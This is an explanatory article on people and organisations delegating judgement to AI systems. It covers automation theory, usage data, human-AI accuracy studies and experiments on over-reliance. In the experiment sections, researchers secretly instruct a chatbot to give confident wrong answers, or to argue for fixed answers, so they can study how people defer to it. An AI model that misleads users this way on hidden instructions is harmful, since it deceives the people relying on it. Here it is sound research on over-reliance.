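# Delegating reasoning and decisions to AI systems: effects on people, organisations and shared knowledge

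## What does it mean to hand thinking over to an AI system?

Delegating reasoning to an AI system means letting it make an inference or a choice that a person or organisation would otherwise have made. A patient delegates an inference by asking a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor, and a bank delegates a choice by letting software turn down loan applications. Most of the recent growth in delegation comes from large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and produce text in response to requests. Two of the best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and the engineers who design cockpits and control rooms all study what happens when people rely on AI systems, and some of their most useful ideas are much older than the systems.

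### What a person can hand over

People have always moved mental work out of their heads. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gave the usual definition of cognitive offloading as taking a physical action that changes what a task requires, so that it demands less mental work. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. With an AI system, the physical action is only typing a question, and the term now covers, more loosely, any use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task.

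Whether people offload a mental task depends partly on how hard it would be to do in their heads and partly on what they believe about their own abilities. Those beliefs can be wrong, and Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* lists this among the paper's main findings. Someone who overrates her memory, for example, may miss an appointment she didn't write down. When she uses an AI system, she has to judge the system's ability as well as her own, often on a question she is asking because she doesn't know the field.

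A person can hand over five kinds of work to an AI system. Storage is keeping information, such as a shopping list, an example used in the review *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*. Calculation is carrying out a procedure the person has already chosen, such as a division. Inference is drawing a conclusion from evidence, such as that a loan applicant will probably repay. Choice is settling on one option, which requires a view of what matters and how much risk is tolerable. Action is carrying out the choice. Someone who hands over only storage or calculation still has to do the reasoning, so delegation starts with inference.

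Psychologists have studied storage the longest, and one of their best-known findings has only partly held up. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reported that volunteers who typed trivia statements into a computer later recalled more of them if they believed the computer would erase them than if they believed it would save them. In another experiment, volunteers who had just faced hard questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, as though the thought of looking up the answer had distracted them. The "Google effect" became a stock example of technology weakening memory. Then Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and the colour-naming result was among the eight that failed to replicate. Guido Hesselmann (2020) also repeated that experiment and found no conclusive evidence for the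 effect. The result about saving has done somewhat better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they regard the saving as reliable. Part of the Google effect may therefore be real, under conditions that the first paper did not identify, but part of it probably is not. This is a reason for caution about experiments on language models and reasoning, because most are only a year or two old and few teams have repeated them.

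### A loan application in four stages

Engineers have a more exact vocabulary for inference, choice and action. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions of a system designers should automate, and how far. Their starting point was that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

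Suppose a loan officer uses software to handle a baker's request to borrow £40,000 for an oven. The software first acquires information by fetching the baker's bank statements, tax returns and credit record. Whoever chooses which records to fetch also limits what the decision can take into account. For example, none of these records shows a lease the baker signed last week that halves her rent. The software then analyses the records to produce an estimate, say a 6% chance of default within three years. Next, it proposes or picks an outcome, such as lending the full amount, refusing, or lending £25,000 at a higher rate. The estimate alone does not settle this choice, because somebody has to decide how much risk the bank will bear and what it owes to a customer of twenty years. Finally, the software sends the letter and releases the money.

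A designer can automate each stage independently, from a little to almost entirely. Automation of decisions is usually measured on a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank developed in 1978. Near the bottom, the software lists the options and leaves the officer to choose. Further up, it suggests one option and acts on it if she approves, or gives her a limited time to veto it. Near the top, it refuses the baker and informs the officer only if it has been set to do so. A bank could truthfully describe several of these arrangements as keeping a person in the loop, even though they leave the officer with very different amounts of thinking to do. Critics have objected that a single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, when a good tool can increase both. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the published levels, and the four stages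 have held up better.

Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging an arrangement first by its effects on the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Complacency matters most at the point where analysis turns into a decision. Once the screen shows "refuse", the officer may go along with it even though the payslips in the file contradict it. This tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contradictory information is called automation bias. It also includes overlooking a problem because the software raised no alarm. How often people follow wrong advice varies a good deal between experiments.

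### What a language model changes

A notebook or a calculator provides an input to reasoning. When the officer uses a calculator to divide the baker's debts by her income, it does only the easy part. The officer still has to know that the ratio is worth calculating, which debts to include and what a ratio of 0.4 means for a small bakery.

A language model can take the whole file and the question "Should we lend?" and return a recommendation with reasons, written like a credit memo. The memo combines much of the selection of facts, the analysis and the decision, and the officer cannot easily separate them. The model may have taken the baker's income from a bad year, or treated a gap in the records as a sign of trouble. The model also generates the reasons in the memo, and they may not describe how it reached its recommendation.

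Handing thinking over to an AI system is new mostly in its range and price. Lenders have used credit scores for decades, and people have always relied on conclusions reached by doctors and accountants. But a credit score covers only one question, and the lender can check it against years of repayments. Accountants charge for their work, so clients consult them sparingly, and they are accountable for their mistakes. People can ask a language model almost anything at almost no cost, and they seldom have any record of how often it is wrong on that kind of question. The wider range and lower price are enough to move delegation from a few specialised decisions into ordinary life.

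The officer can also choose how to use the tool. She could write down her own view of the baker first and then ask the model for the best case against it, which would make the model's answer an input to her own judgement. Other systems make it easier to hand over more of the work. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input at each one, so it can handle the letter and the payment as well as the recommendation.

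### Is the tool part of the thinking?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are part of a person's thinking, not just aids to it. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to say that Inga has a belief about the address and Otto does not, if the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They set four conditions, which Otto meets: he always has the notebook with him, he can consult it easily, he immediately trusts what he reads in it, and he wrote the information there because he had consciously accepted it. They were less sure that the last condition is necessary.

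A chatbot on a phone is always available and easy to consult, and many users trust it at once. But it fails on authorship, because it produces sentences that its user may never have considered. In that respect it is closer to a stranger's advice than to a memory, unlike Otto's notebook, which gives back what Otto once believed. Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) and remains optimistic. He argues that humans have always built thinking systems out of brains and other things, and he points to players of the board game Go, whose own moves became more inventive after programs surpassed them. He also wants people to learn better habits for deciding what to trust.

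If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then testing his memory without it is a little like testing Inga under sedation. On this view, a fall in unassisted performance (how well a person does when the AI is not available) need not be a loss. This is a serious argument, and most people have accepted it for skills such as long division. But it works only where the tool will be available when the person needs it, and where she does not need the skill to notice the tool's errors. Even if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, a wrong address in it could send him to the wrong street.

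### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this weakness in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She observed that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operators have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

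People are bad at both monitoring an automated plant and taking over when something goes wrong. Even a well-motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because the plant is behaving unusually, but skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may no longer be skilled after years of monitoring. Bainbridge also pointed out that later supervisors will lack the experience of running the plant by hand that the first ones had. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on training.

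The same could happen at the bank if software decided 95 of every 100 applications and sent the officer only the five it could not decide. She would see only unusual cases, and would gradually lose the familiarity with ordinary ones that she needs to say what is unusual about them. A trainee who joined next year would never develop that familiarity. Whether professionals who work with AI do lose skills in this way is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from hospitals.

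Her argument assumes that ordinary cases teach people what they need for rare ones, which is truer of flying than of some office work. It also assumes that a person handles the rare failure better than the machine would. If an AI system handled unusual cases better than any loan officer, losing the officers' skill would matter less for the quality of loans, but the bank would have nobody who could tell whether the system still did.

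### How much people delegate now

By the time of OpenAI's 2025 usage study, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Hoe mensen ChatGPT echt gebruiken*, Welingelichte Kringen's Dutch summary of the study. That is about 25 messages a week per user. The daily message total is now out of date, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks.

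The mix of ChatGPT uses has also shifted. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined files that OpenAI released in October 2026, for which a language model had sorted a million consumer messages a month. Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of messages, while practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, rose from 26.1% to 28.1% and became the largest category. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. The sample leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so it understates use at work. The percentages are also less reliable than their decimals suggest. The new files put information seeking at 18.3% of messages in June 2025, while the earlier study put it at 24% using the same classifier instructions (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026).

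Two main measures distinguish working with an AI system from handing it the task. OpenAI's 2025 study, as summarised by Welingelichte Kringen, classified 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing (the user wants a piece of output) and 11% as expressing; 56% of work-related messages were requests for output. Anthropic sorts conversations into augmentation, where the user learns, iterates or gets feedback, and automation, where Claude completes the task with little input from the user. Automation includes "directive" conversations, in which the user sets a task and Claude finishes it with minimal back-and-forth. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) has the latest full set of percentages for Claude.ai, the consumer product. The August figures for augmentation and automation can be calculated from the changes it reports.

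| Claude.ai conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Of which directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation was slightly higher again in February, the month it released Claude Opus 4.6. So people are not steadily handing over more whole tasks, at least in chat. People who had used Claude for six months or more were less likely than newcomers to just give it an instruction and more likely to work through the task with it.

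In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of uses by businesses that build Claude into their own software as automation, compared with about 50% of uses on Claude.ai. The automation share among these businesses had fallen sharply by February 2026, but coding work had also moved there from Claude.ai, so it is hard to know how much of the fall reflects a change in habits.

Both measures record the form of an exchange, which can be a poor guide to how much judgement the user delegates. "Translate this document" counts as automation, though it may hand over very little judgement. If someone asks whether to leave her job, asks two follow-up questions and then does what the model suggests, the exchange may well count as augmentation, or as asking, even though she has delegated one of the larger choices of her life. Nobody has yet published a good count of delegated judgements.

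How much people delegate seems to depend as much on the product as on the person. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in its chat product and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The gap shrank but persisted when the products ran the same model, Claude Sonnet. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but only one prompt in Claude Code.

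When an agent does the work, the user mostly keeps the job of setting the goal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took around ten actions per prompt overall, 12 for users rated as experts and five for novices, so knowing the subject was associated with handing over more at a time. The ratings came from a language model that read the transcripts, and the study leaves out sessions that ran without a user present.

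Evidence on whole firms is more limited. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and they often got the most value where they had reorganised jobs around the system. Anthropic sells Claude to these companies, and interviews cannot establish how common these outcomes are.

Anthropic is an extreme case, and it is reporting on its own product. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and some now build tools to monitor the agents instead. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and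 development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Much of the supervision is also automated. One monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person.

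## When does handing over a judgement produce better decisions?

An organisation that accepts most AI decisions without reading them has judged, knowingly or not, that reading them would cost more than it would save. Whether that judgement is right depends on four quantities, which can be combined in a one-line calculation.

### When checking pays

Suppose a lender lets an AI system decide small loan applications. The system is right with probability *a*, and a wrong decision that nobody catches costs the lender *L*. A loan officer can review a decision at a cost of *v*, mostly her time, and she catches a share *d* of the errors. The system is wrong in a fraction 1 − *a* of cases, so a review saves (1 − *a*) × *d* × *L* on average. Reviewing pays when

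(1 − *a*) × *d* × *L* > *v*

In an invented example, an uncaught error costs £1,000, a review costs £20 and the officer catches 60% of errors. If the system is right 95% of the time, a review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × £1,000 = £30, which is more than it costs. At 98% accuracy, it saves only £12, so the lender does better to let the decisions through without review. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 96.7%.

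Whether review pays depends as much on the officer's skill as on the system's accuracy. If she catches only 30% of errors, reviewing a system that is 95% accurate saves £15 per application, less than the £20 the review costs. The lender would be right to stop reviewing, even though the system has not improved, but it would be worse off than when she was good at catching errors. Its cost per application would rise from £40 (£20 for the review and £20 from missed errors) to £50. Economists have modelled why a firm might still let its workers' skills decline.

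This illustration makes the strong assumptions that every error costs the same, that the lender knows *a* and *d*, and that the officer fully corrects any error she catches and never turns a right decision into a wrong one. It also treats all applications alike, which a sensible lender would not do. Suppose the system is right on 85% of a doubtful fifth of applications and on 97.5% of the rest, which still averages 95%. A review is now worth £90 on a doubtful application and £15 on any other. Reviewing everything leaves the lender £10 better off per application, and reviewing only the doubtful fifth raises that gain to £14.

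It is hard to estimate *a*. If the lender estimates the error rate from the officer's reviews, it counts only the errors she catches, and in experiments people often miss planted errors. If she catches 60% of errors, a system that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong only 3% of the time. A review then seems to be worth £18, so the lender stops checking a system that it should still check.

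### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

The formula also assumes that a reviewer can only help. Researchers have tested this in experiments, but on average they have not found complementarity, which means a person and an AI together doing better than either does alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is strict, because a manager may not know in advance which of the two is better.

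The averages combine very different results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI did better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment in the collection produced both a gain and a loss, using the same design and the same AI accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, where people were weak, the combination did worse than the AI alone, while on pictures of birds it did better than either alone.

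These experiments mostly used older, simpler systems that sort cases into categories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2024 trial by Goh and co-authors in which physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 alone scored well above both.

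| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (physicians' median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The newest comparable evidence shows a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and used an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). More capable AI has therefore not closed this gap, at least in published experiments.

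The second analysis also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They accepted only peer-reviewed work, and peer review is slow, so the models in the sample are probably well behind those now in use. The strict comparison uses fewer than a tenth of the results, and experimenters who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't.

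The type of task may matter too. In the 2024 analysis, combinations showed a loss on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and an apparent gain on creative work such as writing (+0.19). However, the gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some teams of people and AI systems make better decisions than either member does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. The average score was 0.534 when a standard optimisation method fed into a language model and a person made the final decision. Leaving out either the model or the person lowered the score to 0.484 at best. The gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be chance, but it comes from only three versions of one task.

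### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

A person reviewing an AI system's answers may overrule it when it is right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sorts cases by whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision are right. If the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree, it follows from the paper's definitions that the team can outperform the AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's wrong answers than she replaces right ones with wrong ones. To outperform the person as well, the team needs the AI's advice to turn more of her wrong answers right than of her right answers wrong.

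The AI got 27 of every 100 cases wrong in both the bird task and the hotel review task. On the birds, people corrected 17 more of its answers per 100 than they spoiled, but on the reviews they spoiled four more than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. Their hypothesis fits the pattern, because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied.

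The loan example shows why the problem gets worse as systems improve. The officer has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that she could wrongly overturn. If she overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions, her reviews reduce accuracy whenever *a* × *f* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *d*. With 95% accuracy (*a*) and a 60% catch rate (*d*), that happens once she overturns more than about 3.2% of correct decisions. At 98% accuracy, the limit falls to about 1.2%.

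She may also stop intervening. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which people became less willing to correct an algorithm that was much better than they were. The researchers also found that some teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone, even though the people sometimes followed bad advice, as long as the two made mistakes on different cases.

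In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professionals go wrong when they combine their own opinion with an algorithm's. They hired 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with the patient's clinical history, some with an algorithm's estimated probability of disease, some with both and some with neither. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists. The algorithm dates from 2019 and the paper first came out in July 2023, so the findings about the AI are out of date, but those about the radiologists may hold for longer.

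The algorithm's estimates were closer to the specialists' opinion than those of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the algorithm's estimates moved the radiologists' own 18% closer to them but did not improve accuracy on average. The radiologists also had useful information that the algorithm lacked, since clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. A reader who combined that information perfectly with the algorithm's estimates would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

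The researchers then compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. They worked in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a disease is present), because on that scale evidence simply adds up. Apart from random variation, their best-fitting model was

final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the algorithm

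An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both their own opinion and the algorithm's output. The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight and the algorithm's output about a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

Underweighting good advice cannot make decisions worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. The harm came from a second mistake, which was to treat the algorithm's estimate as independent evidence although it was based on the same X-ray the radiologists were reading. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees strong signs of it, and the algorithm estimates a 40% chance. Taken alone, 40% is evidence for the condition, because it is above 20%. But the same strong signs should have produced a higher figure from the algorithm, so the radiologist should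 lower her estimate, and she will raise it instead if she forgets that both estimates come from the same X-ray.

In 22.5% of the readings the researchers examined, the algorithm's estimate supported one conclusion on its own and the opposite one once they accounted for what the radiologist had already seen. Access to the algorithm made those readings worse. More generally, access helped when the algorithm's estimate strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and hurt when the estimate was intermediate. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

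### Do people know when delegation helps?

The studies described so far measured accuracy, but a person deciding whether to use a chatbot usually has only an impression of how much it helps. Several studies have compared such impressions with the time tasks actually took.

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 24 tasks that take under five minutes, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. One group of 401 American adults predicted how long the tasks would take, and another 836 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o, an older model. The first group's predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but they expected AI to save more than a minute per task. People who used AI took almost a minute longer than predicted and were no faster overall than people working alone. AI saved 26 seconds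 on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. On one logic problem, the first group expected AI to save over two minutes, but it added nearly two, partly because GPT-4o's answers were long and hard to follow.

The people who used AI did find the work easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale of effort. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake a saving in effort for a saving in time. Someone might reasonably use AI to save effort even if the task takes just as long. Short tasks also give a chatbot little room to save time, because writing the request and reading the answer take up most of the time. And the researchers told people whether to use AI, while in ordinary life people can skip it for short tasks and use it for long ones.

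An earlier trial with longer tasks had a similarly surprising result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. AI increased the time they took by 19%, although they had forecast a 24% reduction and believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%.

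That figure was uncertain even then, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers also chose which tasks to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the trial overstated the slowdown.

The slowdown appears to have ended. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4% faster, though neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they withheld tasks from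 the trial for the same reason. METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it cannot say by how much.

Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI will speed up, even if they are poor judges of how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

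Estimates of how much AI helps have kept rising. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower figures for the increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The sample is far from representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

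### The case for delegating fully

When an AI system is clearly better than the people who would check its work, it may be better to skip the review, even if a review would be reassuring. Reviewing takes time, and the experiments suggest that it often makes the result worse.

Agarwal and colleagues worked out what this would mean for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. They let each X-ray go to the algorithm, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who could see the algorithm's estimate, and they priced a radiologist's reading at $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the algorithm should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the algorithm's estimate. Seeing the estimate helped radiologists when the algorithm was confident that there was no opacity, but the algorithm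 alone did even better in those cases.

So the best arrangement was mostly to divide the cases between people and the algorithm. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Those experiments differed in other ways too, so the division of labour may not be the cause. The radiology result also depends on radiologists making mistakes when they combine the evidence. If they learned to do this properly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the algorithm's estimate.

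Whether to delegate a decision fully depends as much on the cost of an error as on the system's accuracy. In the loan formula, if an uncaught error costs £100,000, a £20 review is worth paying for even when the system is right 99.9% of the time. A system can also be more accurate than people on average but less accurate on an identifiable group of cases, as the algorithm was on X-rays where its predictions were uncertain. After the reviews stop, somebody still has to measure the system's accuracy, for example by checking a random sample of its decisions. This works best where the correct decision eventually becomes known. A lender finds out which borrowers fail to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

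## Do people check what an AI system tells them?

Reviewing an AI system's decisions is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches enough of its errors. People who ask a chatbot a question usually have no separate reviewer, so mistakes get through unless they notice them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people notice by giving them a chatbot that, unknown to them, was wrong about half the time.

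### Three experiments with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an answer that comes to mind quickly and is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. The three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

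The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those who had the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points fewer (the paper's abstract gives 15). Access also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

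The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, though that influence was still large. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed it would have made the same mistake anyway. If people who ignored the chat window did as well as people without one, wrong advice caused an extra error in about 27% of the cases where people consulted the chatbot. On the same assumption, right advice produced an extra correct answer in about 46% of such cases.

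Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, which they define more narrowly than most psychologists do, as handing over part of the work while still reasoning about the whole. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and giving the correct answer instead as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

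This count uses people's answers as evidence of how they thought. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered, even though she had deliberated. The count would also miss anyone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation.

### Deadlines, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one puzzle, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline cut accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. Under the deadline, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of puzzles when it was right, far more than people with unlimited time solved alone, and 12% when it was wrong. The deadline did not clearly change how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, but in the pooled data people under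 time pressure corrected only 6% of the wrong answers they received. Some of them ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer.

The third experiment tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. Of 450 people recruited online, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. But they still followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it.

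People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. People who did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow them, and in the pooled data the same was true of people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. These are correlations, and people filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected how much they said they trusted AI.

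The third experiment combined payment and feedback, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Two later projects studied them separately. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, but the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People tended to trust the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they saw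 it make mistakes.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) also studied the effect of money, and let people decline to answer. They pointed out that following an AI system is usually sensible, so it is hard to tell whether people who do so have lost some of their judgement or are dividing the work efficiently. They therefore asked about small visual details in films that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

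In one of their experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the model declined 3%. In another, access to the model raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. The researchers then offered 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. People asked the model for advice a little less often and got more questions right, but they still rarely declined to answer. Even with a reminder of the stakes before every question, people with the model declined 8% of the questions, while people without it declined 41%.

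Some newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of these film questions right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often they will encounter them. Together with the work on feedback, they suggest that financial incentives make people somewhat more careful, but that people need to see mistakes to learn which sources to trust. Outside a laboratory, someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a pension or a rash may not find out for years, if ever, whether it was right.

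### When surrender pays

Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy. Their own figures can test this. If the chatbot is right with probability *p* and people behave as they did in the first experiment, access to it changes average accuracy, in percentage points, by

25*p* − 15(1 − *p*)

This is positive whenever *p* is above 37.5% (36% with the unrounded figures). At the 50% used in the experiments, the formula gives a gain of 5 percentage points. The gain was about the same in the second experiment, where people without a deadline solved 52% of puzzles with the chatbot and 47% without it. A chatbot that is wrong half the time can help because people working alone were wrong slightly more often.

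Someone who copied every answer would be right as often as the chatbot, so they would benefit only if it was right more than 45.8% of the time. The actual threshold is lower, partly because people, despite limited checking, rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. Without hidden instructions to make mistakes, GPT-4o would very probably be right on these puzzles well over half the time, so following it would have been reasonable for most participants.

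But the threshold depends on how well people do alone. The same calculation for the third experiment gives a different result for people who were given payment and feedback.

| Puzzles solved | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
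| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

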